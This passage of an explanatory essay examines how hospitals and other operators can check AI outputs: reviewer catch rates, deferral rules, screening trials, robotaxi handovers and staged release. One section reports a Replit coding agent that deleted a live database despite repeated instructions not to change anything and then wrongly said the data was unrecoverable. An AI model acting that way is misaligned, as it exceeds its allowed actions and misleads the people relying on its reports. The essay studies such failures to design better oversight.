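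A more hopeful reply is that most of the failures come from badly designed review, which better procedures could fix. Marcoccia and colleagues' payments made people somewhat more careful, so behaviour can change. This reply is compatible with Green's criticism, provided that somebody tests the better procedure before relying on it. His article also concerned government algorithms, many of which score people for risk. Reviewers can often find out more about whether a drug recommendation or the reading of a scan is right than about whether a risk score is.

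I think Green is right about where the burden of proof belongs, and that the error rates above support him. The same evidence shows that a hospital should use its own measured catch rate in the costing, and zero until it has one, but it doesn't show that review is useless.

### Making review work better

A hospital can have reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's. Reviewers can then compare the two answers, and the hospital can see how often they differ. Wrong advice can still sway reviewers who answer first, as happened with the physicians who used CORA and the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*. It is also unclear whether people must answer first to benefit from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Neither arrangement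 was clearly better than the AI alone.

Recording both answers may help more if someone else settles the disagreements. In the dermatology experiment, the physician and CORA were both wrong in 44 of the 736 decisions, and exactly one was wrong in 219. A third person who settled all 219 correctly would leave at most 44 errors, compared with the 128 that remained when the physicians settled them alone. A real adjudicator would make some mistakes, but there is plenty of room to improve on 128. However, the first reviewer has to do the whole task, so the system saves little or no work.

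Showing reviewers the evidence behind an answer helps them when the answer is right but can mislead them when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 76.9% of the time if a citation seemed supportive and 34.0% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if a citation seemed supportive and in 23 of 25 if none did.

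Nobody assigned the citations at random, so the errors that seemed well supported may have been the more plausible ones. The numbers are also small. Even so, a reviewer probably shouldn't depend only on evidence the system selected. A pharmacist who looks up the dose in a handbook can find a contradicting passage that the system would probably not have displayed.

The findings on explanations are also mixed. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI when it explained its output. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* describes, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. These results could both hold if explanations make people more willing to accept advice, whether or not it is right. That would raise average accuracy when the advice is mostly right, but it would not help people catch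 errors.

Showing reviewers the system's confidence has a similar limit. If almost every answer carries a high confidence score, as GPT-4o's did on the nursing exam, reviewers will either ignore the score or take it as reassurance. A hospital should therefore measure how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones (its AUROC) before showing it to anyone.

A hospital can plant errors to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could insert wrong outputs from its own earlier test into the review queue and stop any that the reviewer approves from reaching a patient. Planting errors also makes them less rare. If 10,000 outputs contain 200 real errors, adding 200 planted ones raises the share of outputs with errors from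 2% to 3.9%.

A useful estimate of a reviewer's catch rate requires a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 has a measured rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 90 out of 100, it runs from about 82% to 95%. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, including plausible ones, because catching absurd doses shows only that a reviewer is paying some attention. Reviewers may also change outputs that were right, and the only way to learn this overturn rate is to check a sample of their changes.

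Limits on workload are common in similar jobs. US federal rules allow a laboratory technologist to examine no more than 100 slides for signs of cancer in 24 hours. There is much less evidence for setting a limit on reviewing AI output, so a hospital would have to find its own by testing what share of planted errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift, and on quiet and busy days. It can at least rule out some workloads by arithmetic. If a proper check takes four minutes, one person can do about 100 in a seven-hour day, so if the hospital assigns 300, most won't get a proper check.

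### Having the AI review the person

A person can also decide first and have the system raise concerns afterwards. If the system then misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the system, unless the clinician has become less careful. The main dangers are false alarms, which waste time or lead a clinician to abandon a good decision, and correct warnings that clinicians ignore.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried this on a large scale. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes at several points during a visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can still go ahead. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians randomly assigned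 to work with or without the tool, over 39,849 visits.

Independent physicians rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI tool. Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

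In the first month, the share of visits that ended with a problem still marked red was only slightly lower for clinicians who saw the tool's alerts than for colleagues who didn't. Penda's managers thought most of the alerts were sound, so they appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and showed each one how often they left a red alert unresolved. That share then fell substantially. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts, since the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. This is some evidence against the worry about lost skill, although clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

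The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version ran as soon as the clinician finished a section of the notes.

A later trial in the same network measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians,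 the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Experts did rate the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, which fits the earlier study. Better records may not have led to better health, or the benefit may have been too small to detect when only 2% of treatments failed. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. They found no harm from the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

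The trial also shows how much depends on the clinician's response to an alert. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians received no extra incentives to use the tool, so the trial doesn't show whether coaching like that in the earlier study would have improved patients' health.

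Automation bias can return even in this order. Early versions of AI Consult showed nothing when there was no concern, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green mark so they wouldn't have to wait, but a clinician could easily read it as approval. A hospital that copies the design should plant errors here too, and count how often a wrong decision gets a green mark and goes ahead.

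## Sending only some cases to people

A hospital can let the system decide the cases it handles well and send the rest to a person, instead of having a person review every output. To choose which cases to send, the hospital has to consider where reviewers are likely to be wrong as well as where the system is, because reviewers are also better at some cases than others.

### The deferral rule

A system should defer a case when the person's expected loss, plus the cost of the person's time, is lower than the system's expected loss. If every error costs K and every review costs c, that means deferring when

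K · P(person wrong) + c < K · P(system wrong),

where both probabilities are for that particular kind of case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferral in the same way, as a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed charge for asking.

A confidence cutoff considers how likely the model is to be wrong, but not how likely the person is to be wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates the problem with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so a confidence cutoff would send them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

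In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions. The doctor does especially well on lesions that have changed, because she can compare them with the patient's records.

| Kind of lesion | Cases | System wrong | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 2% | 3% |
| Without pigment | 100 | 30% | 40% |
| Changed since the last visit | 100 | 20% | 5% |

Suppose the system's confidence is perfectly calibrated, at 98%, 70% and 80% for the three kinds of lesion.

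| Cases the doctor decides | Errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 66 |
| All | 69 |
| The 200 with the lowest confidence | 61 |
| The 100 with the lowest confidence | 76 |
| The 100 changed lesions | 51 |

If the doctor has time for only 100 cases, sending her the ones with the lowest confidence is worse than sending her none. The system correctly identifies the cases it is worst at, but the doctor is worst at them too. If an error costs 500 and a review costs 5, a changed lesion has an expected cost of 100 if the system decides and 30 if the doctor does, so the clinic should send it to her. A lesion without pigment has an expected cost of 150 with the system and 205 with the doctor. Neither is accurate enough on these lesions, and the clinic would probably do better to take a biopsy, but the rule can select a biopsy only if the clinic includes it as an option.

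Madras and colleagues prove that a confidence cutoff is equivalent to the deferral rule if the person's expected loss is the same in every case. They also apply the rule to fairness. If a doctor tends to misjudge one group of patients, a less biased system should defer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

### Learning from past human decisions

In learning to defer, a developer trains a model to predict and to decide when to pass a case on, using a record of what people decided in the past. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more label. For each training case, the model divides a total share of 1 among the possible answers and "defer", and training minimises

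−log s(right answer) − [expert was right] · log s(defer),

where s is the share and the bracket equals 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 otherwise. The model therefore gains from a large "defer" share only on the kinds of case that the expert tends to get right.

Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right, and q the chance that the expert is right. After ideal training, the best answer gets a share of p/(1 + q) and "defer" gets q/(1 + q). With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the shares are 0.37 and 0.47, so the model defers. It defers whenever q is at least p. This is the deferral rule when all errors count equally and the expert's time is ignored. Mozannar and Sontag note that a penalty for using the expert's time is easy to add.

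A simpler method is to train the model alone, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this makes poor use of a simple model's limited abilities. In their illustration, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can only draw a straight boundary between the classes. If the model is trained on everyone, it does badly on both groups. Training it together with the deferral decision lets it leave the larger group to the expert and learn to classify the smaller one.

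Both methods need cases where the correct answer is known and the expert's decision was recorded, and a hospital may have few of them. If a doctor made 5 errors in 100 changed lesions, the 95% confidence interval for her error rate runs from about 2% to 11%, clearly below the system's 20%. If she made 1 error in 20, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%, and the hospital can't tell whether she or the system should decide. Some answers will also never be known, because nobody takes a biopsy from a patient whose doctor saw nothing wrong.

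Madras and colleagues suggest combining the decisions of many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This would provide more decisions to learn from, though it could hide an individual doctor's weakness. Madras and colleagues had trouble finding real decisions for their experiments and partly simulated them. Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for their chest X-ray test, so neither paper shows how well the method works with actual doctors.

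CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, came closer. It is an add-on to an existing diagnostic model, and Maginative's *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer* points out that a hospital can use it without rebuilding that model. For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It finds the score ranges where the clinicians were more accurate than the model, and refers new cases in those ranges to clinicians.

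On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two human readers with an arbitrator, and missed no more cancers. It also cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. But the test used decisions that clinicians had made years earlier, when no system was deferring cases to them. As of October 2026, no hospital seems to have reported a prospective test, in which CoDoC defers incoming cases to clinicians.

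The division of labour that CoDoC looks for seems to exist in other fields too. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them cut the number that needed a radiologist by 74–92%, again on test sets rather than in everyday use.

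### Breast screening

Breast screening has produced the most evidence from actual use. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than 1 woman in 100 has a cancer they can find. Software that identifies the mammograms least in need of a second reader could therefore save a lot of work.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those with higher scores. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033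 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for more tests with AI and 2.0% without. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers is a better test. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 with AI and 93 without.

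The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers wanted to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 only just meets that standard. The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that AI support reduces them. Screening with AI detected a significantly larger share of all the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. I find this convincing evidence that most mammograms didn't need a second reader, given this software and these radiologists. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI support, according to Lund University.

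The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use the AI software for it. A mammogram counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used it. The software tagged 57% of all mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed a warning if the radiologist had finished reading and found nothing. It made no prediction about the rest.

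| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised | Radiologists chose when to use AI |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | 22 and 20 (interim) | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Reading | 44% less | 43% less time on mammograms tagged normal than on others |

The PRAIM rates in the table include a statistical correction, and the conclusion about recalls depends on it. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest, so the two groups differed from the start. Before correction, the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4 without it. After correction, it was lower with AI. The correction also widened the difference in cancers found, which had been 6.4 per 1,000 with AI against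 6.0 without. Eisemann and colleagues checked the correction in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed this correction. Researchers from Vara, the company that makes the AI software, took part in the study.

The warnings seem to have been useful. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were right. Many of the additional cancers in PRAIM were at a very early stage, confined to the milk ducts, and some of these might never have spread.

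### Risk scores and self-knowledge

Both studies used an estimate of how likely a woman was to have cancer, which is different from how likely the software was to be wrong. Neither tested whether the software could detect its own errors.

Suppose the software estimates a 3% risk of cancer for one woman and a 0.1% risk for another. If it had to answer yes or no, it would answer no for both, with 97% and 99.9% confidence. The first woman gets a second reader because missing a cancer is so harmful, even though the software is very probably right about her. A woman with an estimated risk of 97% would get a second reader too, and the software would be just as confident about her as about the woman with a 3% risk. To flag its own errors, the software would have to detect that an estimate was wrong, such as a 0.1% risk for a woman with a visible tumour. PRAIM's software comes a little closer to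 this because it gives no answer for mammograms with middling scores, but those scores are still estimates of risk.

So a hospital can divide work safely with an ordinary risk score, even if the system cannot reliably flag its own errors, as long as the score is accurate enough and someone has tested the whole arrangement. But breast screening is an unusually favourable setting, because the question is the same for every patient, nearly all patients are healthy, and missed cancers are eventually found. At least one radiologist also read every mammogram in both studies, so neither shows what would happen if the software decided alone.

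Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged normal. Radiologists' reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. The radiologists would have missed 20 cancers that they found among the 154,891 AI-supported mammograms tagged normal. The true number of cancers in those mammograms is probably higher, because the radiologists had seen the tag and may have missed some themselves.

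### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Some companies sell software that reports normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained a CE mark for one such product, ChestLink, in 2022. The mark allows hospitals in the European Union to buy it, but there is little public information on how many hospitals have stopped having radiologists read the X-rays it clears.

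In a Danish study from 2023, Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial system of this kind on past X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It cleared 130 X-rays, but 10 of them were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. The 120 it cleared correctly were only 28% of the normal X-rays and 8% of the total. The system missed 1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists who wrote the original reports had missed more than a quarter, so on this evidence the system was safer. Even so, about 8% of the X-rays it cleared were abnormal.

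The software in PRAIM tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, seven times the share that the Danish system cleared. This is partly because most women who attend screening are healthy, whereas 72% of the Danish patients had abnormal X-rays. A hospital can therefore start estimating how much work such a system would save by counting its own normal X-rays.

### Errors that stay with the system

Deferral can't correct an error in a case the system keeps. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* gives an idea of how common these errors are in breast screening, by applying two versions of the software used in MASAI to past Norwegian mammograms. About 55% of the interval cancers scored below 10, so under MASAI's rules only one radiologist would have read them. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists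 had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on the interval cancers.

A second reader would not have caught most of these interval cancers either. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found signs of cancer in only 37. The other 82 women may have had tumours that were still invisible or had not yet formed.

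A hospital can estimate how many errors remain in the cases the system doesn't send to people by having people check a random sample of them, but rare errors need a very large sample. Across PRAIM as a whole, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 mammograms tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. A sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. Outside checks, such as a table of maximum doses, are often an easier way to catch rare errors.

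### Queues and hard cases

A cutoff determines which cases the system defers, but how many it defers depends on the cases that arrive. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and defers 10%, and its reviewers have time for 100. If a new scanner produces slightly unfamiliar images and the system starts to defer 15%, 50 cases are left over every day. After ten days, 500 patients are waiting and the backlog is five days' work. Some of those patients may not be able to wait, and a driver who has to take over from an automated car must do so immediately. If a manager changes the cutoff so that the system defers fewer cases and the backlog clears, the error rate the hospital established by testing the old cutoff no longer applies.

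In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a limit on deferrals into a system that sorted photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti into those with and without an animal. The system deferred when the model's score fell between two cutoffs, which the researchers chose to give the highest accuracy on past human labels without deferring more than a set share of the photographs. With that share set at 1%, people would have to review about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000. A hospital can do the same by raising c, the charge for a person's time in the deferral rule, until the expected number of deferred cases fits the staff available. The rule then defers only the cases in which a person improves most on the system. The hospital also needs some spare capacity, since an average of 100 cases a day means more than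 100 on many days.

Deferred cases also take longer than average. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI software spent a mean of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Removing the normal ones would cut that group's mammograms by 59% but its reading time by only about 46%. A manager who planned staffing by the number of cases would schedule too few radiologists.

People are also less accurate on deferred cases than their overall record suggests. Individual volunteers had labelled 96% of an earlier set of Serengeti photographs correctly. Bondi and colleagues then gave 198 people recruited online a set of 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. When people saw no prediction, they correctly labelled 66% of the photographs that the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, no better than chance. Different people had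 made the earlier labels, so not all of the drop is due to harder photographs. Still, people did worse on the photographs where the model needed correcting, as the doctor did with the lesions that lacked pigment.

### How a deferral affects the reviewer's judgement

Retrospective tests like CoDoC's assume that people decide a deferred case as they would without AI. Bondi and colleagues tested this by varying the message shown with each photograph. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph.

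Showing the model's prediction made people less accurate overall. When people saw the prediction alone and it was wrong, their accuracy was 41.9%, compared with about 51% under the other three kinds of message. A correct prediction raised accuracy, but by less than a wrong one lowered it, because people already agreed with the model on most of the photographs it got right. Being misled by a wrong prediction is a form of automation bias, and deferral makes it worse by selecting cases in which the prediction is unreliable. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results will apply to other tasks, but hiding the prediction on a deferred case seems a sensible starting point.

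A later experiment with clinicians was less encouraging. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the AI replaced every wrong prediction and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you".

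The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of the few right ones it withheld.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed the unneeded treatments they had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. In this illness, a missed treatment can do more harm than an unneeded one. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would let some wrong predictions through, so it would probably do worse.

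Jabbour and colleagues think that clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that the condition was absent, although every clinician in that group had first confirmed that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the conditions without one. Neither problem could arise for Bondi and colleagues' participants, who answered only one question about each photograph. In Jabbour and colleagues' survey, clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, and missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, so clinicians may also have treated less readily as the survey went on.

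Experience might reduce the problem. Clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work missed 13 percentage points more of the needed treatments with deferral than without AI, while those who had used one missed 2 points more. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effect of experience from the effects of age and profession.

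A hospital that defers some cases to reviewers should therefore measure their error rate on those cases while showing them the on-screen message they will see in practice, and use that rate in the deferral rule. The reviewers' past error rate without AI is only a first estimate, and it would have been wrong in both of these experiments.

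## Limiting the task, releasing in stages and monitoring

If the system's flags miss too many errors and reviewers miss too many of the rest, a hospital can still control which cases the system gets and how much harm a wrong answer can do, because neither control depends on the system recognizing its own errors.

### Choosing the permitted cases

A hospital can decide which cases a model handles using facts it already has, such as the patient's age, the drug or the camera that took the image, and this works even if the model's confidence scores are worthless. Suppose a dosing assistant makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and 120 of them are in the 400 cases involving children. Sending every child's dose to a pharmacist instead leaves the assistant with 80 errors in 9,600 cases, which cuts its error rate from 2% to 0.83%. Excluding 400 cases at random would remove only about 8 errors.

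The hospital can write a rule only for a weakness it has found, so its own test needs to show results for each group of patients. The rule also depends on accurate records, since a child with the wrong date of birth could get past a rule that excludes children. Someone still has to handle every excluded case, as with deferred cases.

A cap on the dose, the payment or the number of files affected limits the harm from any single error, including the rare one that could outweigh all the others. A delay before an action takes effect gives people time to cancel it, but this helps only if something is likely to reveal the error in that time.

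### Retinal screening

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

The authorisation covered adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinal damage. The software also rejects poor-quality images. Staff then retake them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary, and refer the patient if the new images are still unusable. This check only establishes whether the photograph shows enough of the retina in enough detail, so a photograph that passes can still get a wrong diagnosis with no warning.

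In the pivotal trial, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites and had complete results for 819. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). Of the 581 people it cleared, it should have referred 25 (4.3%). The design tolerates these unflagged errors because the disease usually progresses slowly and the next test may find it. That is less likely if the patient doesn't return or the software repeats its mistake on the same eye.

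About 96% of the participants in the trial had usable images. In ordinary clinics the share can be much lower. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a different system, made by Google, in clinics in Thailand, where it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. Some rooms were too bright for good photographs, and patients whose images were rejected faced a trip to a specialist elsewhere. A rule for rejecting poor images that causes little trouble in a trial can therefore create a lot of work in ordinary use.

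The system performed well when it gave an answer. In a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system detected 91% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 85% for specialists. Other products may do worse. Lee and colleagues (2021) tested seven systems on images from almost 24,000 US veterans, and the share of disease they detected ranged from 51% to 86%.

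An imperfect test may be better than the alternative. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone assigned to the AI exam completed it, but only 22% of those referred to a specialist completed an exam within six months. If these rates applied to 100 people with the disease, a test that detects 87% of cases would find 87 of them, and a specialist who never missed a case would find 22.

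### Automated driving

Manufacturers of automated cars specify in advance the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, because it can't simply decline to act halfway through a junction. They call these conditions the car's operational design domain. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, originally worked only in dense traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h. The driver could look away from the road but had to take over on request. Under the international regulation for such systems, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds for the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself.

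Ten seconds is enough for many drivers to resume control, but not for all. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds and 433 metres in 26. Drivers may also need longer to drive well after taking the wheel, since Merat and colleagues (2014) found that steering took 35–40 seconds to settle.

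A self-driving car can plan to hand over to the driver at a motorway exit because the exit is on the map. An unplanned handover usually depends on the software detecting that it is failing. If it has classified a stationary lorry as a bridge, it won't alert the driver. Handing over to the driver is therefore a reasonable way to deal with a system's known limits, but a poor way to deal with errors it doesn't flag.

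Robotaxis have no driver to take over. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, has its cars send questions to remote staff, such as how to get past a blocked lane. The staff give advice, but the car still controls its own steering and brakes. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

That ratio works only if the cars rarely need help at the same moment. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the surge in requests caused delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

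A fallback action, such as pulling over to stop, can also be unsafe. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact, and that error led it to pull over. Designers therefore need to test the fallback on cases where the system is wrong about its situation.

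Despite these failures, the overall record is good. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The comparison covers only the places and conditions in which Waymo operates, so it supports using driverless cars under those limits but is little evidence of how they would perform without them.

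### Actions that cannot be undone

A software agent can do damage much faster than anyone can review its actions. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the software company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies, although he had repeatedly told it not to make any changes. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

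The agent was therefore wrong twice, and believing its second error could have made a temporary loss permanent. Lemkin's instruction had no effect because it was only text, which the model could fail to follow. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve recovery from backups and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

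These changes suggest that the designer should start with the easiest protection, which is to give the agent access only to what it needs. Next, the designer can make the remaining actions reversible, for example by having "delete" move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. The agent shouldn't be able to empty that folder or alter the backups. Somebody should also test the backups regularly, so that nobody has to rely on the agent to say whether recovery is possible.

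Some actions will still be irreversible, such as sending a payment or an email. The software that carries out these actions should block them until a person confirms. The confirmation request should show the effect as calculated by a separate program, such as "delete 1,206 records from the live database", because the agent's own summary might describe the same action as "clean up test data".

Too many confirmation requests would recreate the problem of human reviewers missing rare errors. If an agent asks for confirmation 200 times a day and only one request a month is dangerous, people will learn to approve them all. Making actions reversible also makes confirmation more useful, because people see fewer requests and a larger share of them matter.

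### Releasing a system in stages

Limiting a system's task doesn't show how well the system will perform it. A hospital can find out at lower risk by increasing the system's authority in stages, starting with a silent trial, in which the system processes real cases as they arrive and records its answers without showing them to staff.

Kwong and colleagues (2022) developed a model to detect blocked kidneys in infants from ultrasound images and tested it in silent trials at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the first silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers found that the trial data differed from the development data in the infants' ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After they corrected the problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. The early failure harmed nobody, because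 no doctor had seen the predictions.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the system, so the next stage is to use its outputs with full human review. Only after that should the hospital let some outputs take effect without review and check a sample of them. The conditions for moving forward and back might look like this:

| Stage | Move on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The upper bound on the error rate is below the limit for local cases | The software or the type of input changes |
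| Full review | Reviewers catch enough planted errors, and the error rate after review is below the limit | A serious error reaches a patient |
| Sampled review | Audits stay below the limit as the number of cases grows | An audit finds too many errors, or one error causes serious harm |

The hospital should write down specific numbers before the first stage begins. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for a system and reduced the staff may explain away a bad result. The hospital also needs to keep enough trained people to resume full review.

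### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah began a public experiment with staged release in January 2026. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

Many of the limits apply regardless of the model's confidence. The system may renew prescriptions for only 192 listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients must verify their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the system compares the details with a national prescription database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over. Patients can ask for a physician at any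 point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal back to one.

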